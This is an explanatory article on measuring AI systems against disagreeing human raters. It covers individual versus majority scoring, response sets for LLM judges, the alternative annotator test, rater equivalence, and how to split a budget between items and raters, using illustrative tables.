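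Developers usually combine several people's ratings into a majority label and score the system against that. Resnick and colleagues argue that when there is no objective answer, it is better to score the system against each rater separately and average the scores. They imagine a set of items on which people always split 60–40, and a system that always gives the more common answer. The system agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, but its score against a panel's majority vote approaches 100% as the panel grows.

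Scoring against majority labels can also rank two systems in the wrong order. In an invented example, 95% of people agree on the answer to each of 50 clear items, and 55% agree on the answer to each of 50 divisive ones.

| | System E | System F |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the majority on clear items | 50 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Matches the majority on divisive items | 25 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Score against the majority | 75% | 90% |
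| Average score against individual raters | 72.5% | 66% |

System F gives ten answers that almost everyone rejects. Under the majority score, it can make up for them by matching the majority on the divisive items, where only slightly more people agree with the majority answer than disagree with it.

Resnick and colleagues also recommend scoring against individual raters for some questions that have right answers. A missed tumour harms the patient equally whether it was easy or hard to see, but a hospital may face more legal trouble over one that 90% of radiologists would have spotted. Scoring against individuals penalises such obvious mistakes more heavily. If all mistakes matter equally, the system should be scored against ground truth, such as a later biopsy. Resnick and colleagues prove that, without ground truth, no panel of any size is guaranteed to give the right score, and that a panel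 of three can rank two systems wrongly even when a single rater would rank them correctly.

They consider this last situation uncommon because obvious errors usually do more damage than borderline ones. That is doubtful for chatbots. A user is more likely to notice an absurd medical claim than a subtly false one, so the subtle one may well do more harm. Individual scoring would nevertheless give it less weight.

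Scoring an AI against individual raters also depends on who the raters are. Resnick and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Sen and colleagues in which algorithms that did well against labels from workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, could do worse against labels from other groups. An average over raters represents the public only if the raters are representative of the public.

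### When one rater would accept two answers

A single rater may also think that more than one answer is reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when researchers ignore this while choosing an automated judge. Researchers usually use forced choice, in which the rater must pick one answer. They can instead ask for a response set, meaning every answer the rater considers reasonable. The response set for "Is this reply toxic?" can be "yes", "no" or both.

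When raters must choose one answer, their choices don't show their response sets, meaning all the answers they consider reasonable. If 70% of raters answer "no", they may all think "no" is the only reasonable answer, or many of them may have been willing to accept "yes" too. People and language models may also tend to choose differently between two reasonable answers, which can make a good judge look bad.

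Suppose people rate 100 replies as "toxic" or "not toxic". For 50 of the replies, they find only one answer reasonable. For the other 50, they would accept either answer, but would choose "not toxic" if they had to pick one.

| | Judge G | Judge H |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the clear replies | 50 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Answer on the borderline replies | "toxic" | "not toxic" |
| Matches people's forced choices | 50% | 85% |
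| Gives an answer people find reasonable | 100% | 85% |
| Right decisions if the site removes anything people could reasonably call toxic | 100% | 35% |

Forced choice favours judge H, although judge G never gives an unreasonable answer. H would be the better choice only for a site that wanted to leave the borderline replies up, where it would be right on 85% of replies and G on 50%. Whoever runs the site has to set that policy, and forced choices don't show how many replies the policy affects.

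Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 real rating tasks. When they selected a judge by its agreement with forced choices, it performed up to 31% worse than the judge selected by their response-set method. The typical loss may have been much smaller.

The size of the loss depends on how many raters would accept a second answer, which existing datasets seldom record. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), used online comments that people had rated by forced choice. The researchers therefore had to assume how often someone who had answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". They then measured how often each judge's decisions would match people's if a site removed every comment that at least half of raters might call toxic.

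If nobody would have accepted a second answer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 made the same decision as people on 61% of comments and Mistral Small on 6%. If 30% would have, Mistral Small matched people on 84% and Sonnet on 55%. Sonnet agreed better with forced choices in both cases, so a developer who wants to know which judge is better has to collect response sets, or at least add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it when both answers are reasonable.

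The earlier version also simulated careless raters. It defines a rater's stable response set as the answers they would consistently accept if they worked carefully, and counts any departure from it as an error. Even when raters made such errors 30% of the time, the errors usually affected the choice of judge less than forced choice did. But the simulated judges did not share the raters' errors, and shared errors are the kind that can reverse a ranking. The number of ratings per item mattered more than either problem, and going from one to three brought the largest improvement. A single rating with a "maybe" option worked about as well as three without it.

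With response sets, a rater may tick both answers because both are defensible or because they don't know which is right. On a factual question, such as whether antibiotics cure colds, ticking both shows only that the rater doesn't know the answer. The instructions should therefore offer "I don't know" as a separate option.

### Can a model replace a rater?

Researchers who want a language model to do their labelling need to decide how well it must match people. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, object that there is no accepted threshold for the usual measures of agreement, and that these measures can't show whether the model is a better choice than another person. They propose comparing the model with each rater in turn:

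1. At least three people and the model rate the same 50 to 100 items.
2. The researchers leave out one person. On each item, they check whether the model or that person is closer to the remaining raters. A tie counts as a success for both.
3. They compare the two success rates, giving the model a bonus because it is cheaper and faster, and test whether its lead could be due to chance.
4. They repeat this for every rater. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

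Suppose on 100 items the model does at least as well as one rater 88 times, and the rater does at least as well as the model 85 times. They tie on 73 items, so the model does better on 15 and the rater on 12. The model's lead of three points is only about 0.6 standard errors, which could easily be luck. With a bonus of ten points, the lead becomes 13 points, or 2.5 standard errors, and the model beats this rater. The size of the bonus can decide the result, and it represents how much quality the researchers would give up for cheaper labels, so they should choose it before they see the ratings. A larger bonus is easier to justify if the alternative is an expensive specialist.

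Calderon and colleagues tried six language models and four ways of prompting them on ten datasets, two of which included images. The datasets had 3 to 13 raters each, ranging from crowdworkers to experts. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one model passed the test with at least one kind of prompt. Commercial models such as GPT-4o did better than the open ones. Showing a model some examples generally helped, but asking it to reason step by step or combining several models did not bring similar gains.

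Nine out of ten is a generous count, because testing six models with four kinds of prompt gave many chances to pass. A researcher who tries 24 combinations on 50 items and keeps the best may be selecting partly for luck. Choosing the combination on one set of items and testing it on another would avoid this.

The test proposed by Calderon and colleagues measures only how close a model is to the other raters, so a model can pass because it shares their mistakes or fail because it avoids them. Calderon and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that researchers can confidently rely on a model that passes.

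The test can also favour a model that hides disagreement. Suppose people split 70–30 on every item. Two randomly chosen people agree 58% of the time, while a model that always gives the more common answer agrees with a random person 70% of the time. The model scores higher than a typical person even though it never gives the minority answer. If it replaced all the raters, every 70–30 split would look unanimous. Passing the test is therefore better evidence that a model can supply majority labels than that it can stand in for a varied group of people. Calderon and colleagues suggest a modified version that accounts for minority opinions on subjective tasks.

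### How many people is a system worth?

A system's score against individual raters can look poor even if no system could do much better. Resnick and colleagues therefore compare the system with groups of people scored on the same test. They set some raters aside to do the scoring and combine other raters' labels into panels of one, two, three and so on. The system's rater equivalence is the size of the smallest panel that outscores it.

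Suppose that on each item, 80% of people give the same answer, but that answer varies between items. Each panel takes a majority vote, and the researchers check how often its vote matches the answer of another randomly chosen person.

| People on the panel | Matches another person |
|---|---|
| 1 | 68.0% |
| 3 | 73.8% |
| 5 | 76.5% |
| 7 | 78.0% |
| Unlimited | 80.0% |

A system that scores 75% does better than three people but worse than five. Four people who settle ties with a coin do no better than three, so the system's rater equivalence is five. If the company currently has one person check each post, the system would predict other people's verdicts better than that person does, even though 75% sounds low.

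The result depends on how the panel combines its labels, because a poor method makes the system look better compared with people. Resnick and colleagues propose using the labels so far to calculate how likely the next rater is to give each answer. They prove that this method is the best possible when the score is cross-entropy, which rewards accurate probabilities rather than just correct guesses.

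When people barely agree, rater equivalence becomes very sensitive to small changes in the score. If every item splits 55–45, one person matches another 50.5% of the time, and even an unlimited panel would match a person only 55% of the time. A system that scores 52% is then equivalent to a panel of about 27 people, and one that scores 53% to a panel of about 70. With 1,000 items, the margin of error on either score is about three points, so the difference between 27 and 70 could easily be due to chance.

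The panel and the people who do the scoring can come from different groups. In a university course, students could form the panel and the professor could supply the scores. This would show how many student graders it takes to match the professor as well as the system does. Resnick and colleagues warn that a system could beat a panel of three overall but still do worse on one group's work, such as assignments by female students. Because other raters are still the standard, a system can also reach a high rater equivalence by predicting their shared mistakes.

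### More items or more raters?

Measuring disagreement requires several ratings per item, so a developer with a fixed budget can afford fewer items. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes a Google Research study of this tradeoff. The researchers built a simulator from real ratings and used it to compare two models known to differ in quality. They varied the number of items from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from one to 500, and checked which combinations reliably detected the difference.

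The ratings came from four collections:

- 107,620 social media comments, which 17,280 people had labelled for toxicity
- 350 conversations with chatbots, which 123 people had rated on 16 aspects of safety
- 4,554 items that 4,309 people from 21 countries had labelled for offensiveness
- 2,000 tweets about jobs, with five raters each, who answered three questions about every tweet

When researchers only wanted to know how often a model matched the majority, spending the budget on more items helped more than spending it on more raters. To measure how well the model captured the range of opinion, they needed more raters per item, often over ten. Korn and Welty note that most researchers use between one and five.

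A simplified example shows why. Suppose a developer can afford 1,000 ratings for each of two systems, which answer separate sets of questions. One system matches the population's majority view on 85% of items and the other on 75%. Each rater gives the majority view 80% of the time. In the bottom row of the table, a model instead has to predict how people will split on an item where the true split is 60–40.

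| | 1,000 items, 1 rater each | 200 items, 5 raters each | 50 items, 20 raters each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gap between the two scores | 6.0 points | 8.8 points | 10.0 points |
| Standard error of the gap | 2.1 points | 4.2 points | 7.9 points |
| Gap in standard errors | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Average apparent error of a perfect prediction of the split | 48 points | 17 points | 9 points |

Using more raters per item makes the majority labels more accurate, which widens the measured gap between the systems. But it also leaves fewer items, which increases the standard error proportionally more than the gap. The developer is therefore most likely to detect the difference with one rater per item.

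One rater per item is close to useless for testing how well a model predicts the split among raters. If a model correctly predicts that 60% of raters would choose a label, the observed share from one rater will be either 0% or 100%, so the prediction will appear to be off by 48 points on average. Adding items makes the estimate of this apparent error more precise, but only adding raters per item reduces it. Without more raters, a perfect model is hard to tell from a mediocre one.

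*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind the post, reports that 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough to compare models reliably on at least one measure of performance for every dataset, though not on all measures. The smallest sufficient budget almost always involved more than ten raters per item. At 20 raters each, 1,000 ratings cover only 50 items. That may be enough to show which of two models better reflects people's opinions on typical items, but a test of that size has a 61% chance of including no example of a failure that affects one item in a hundred.
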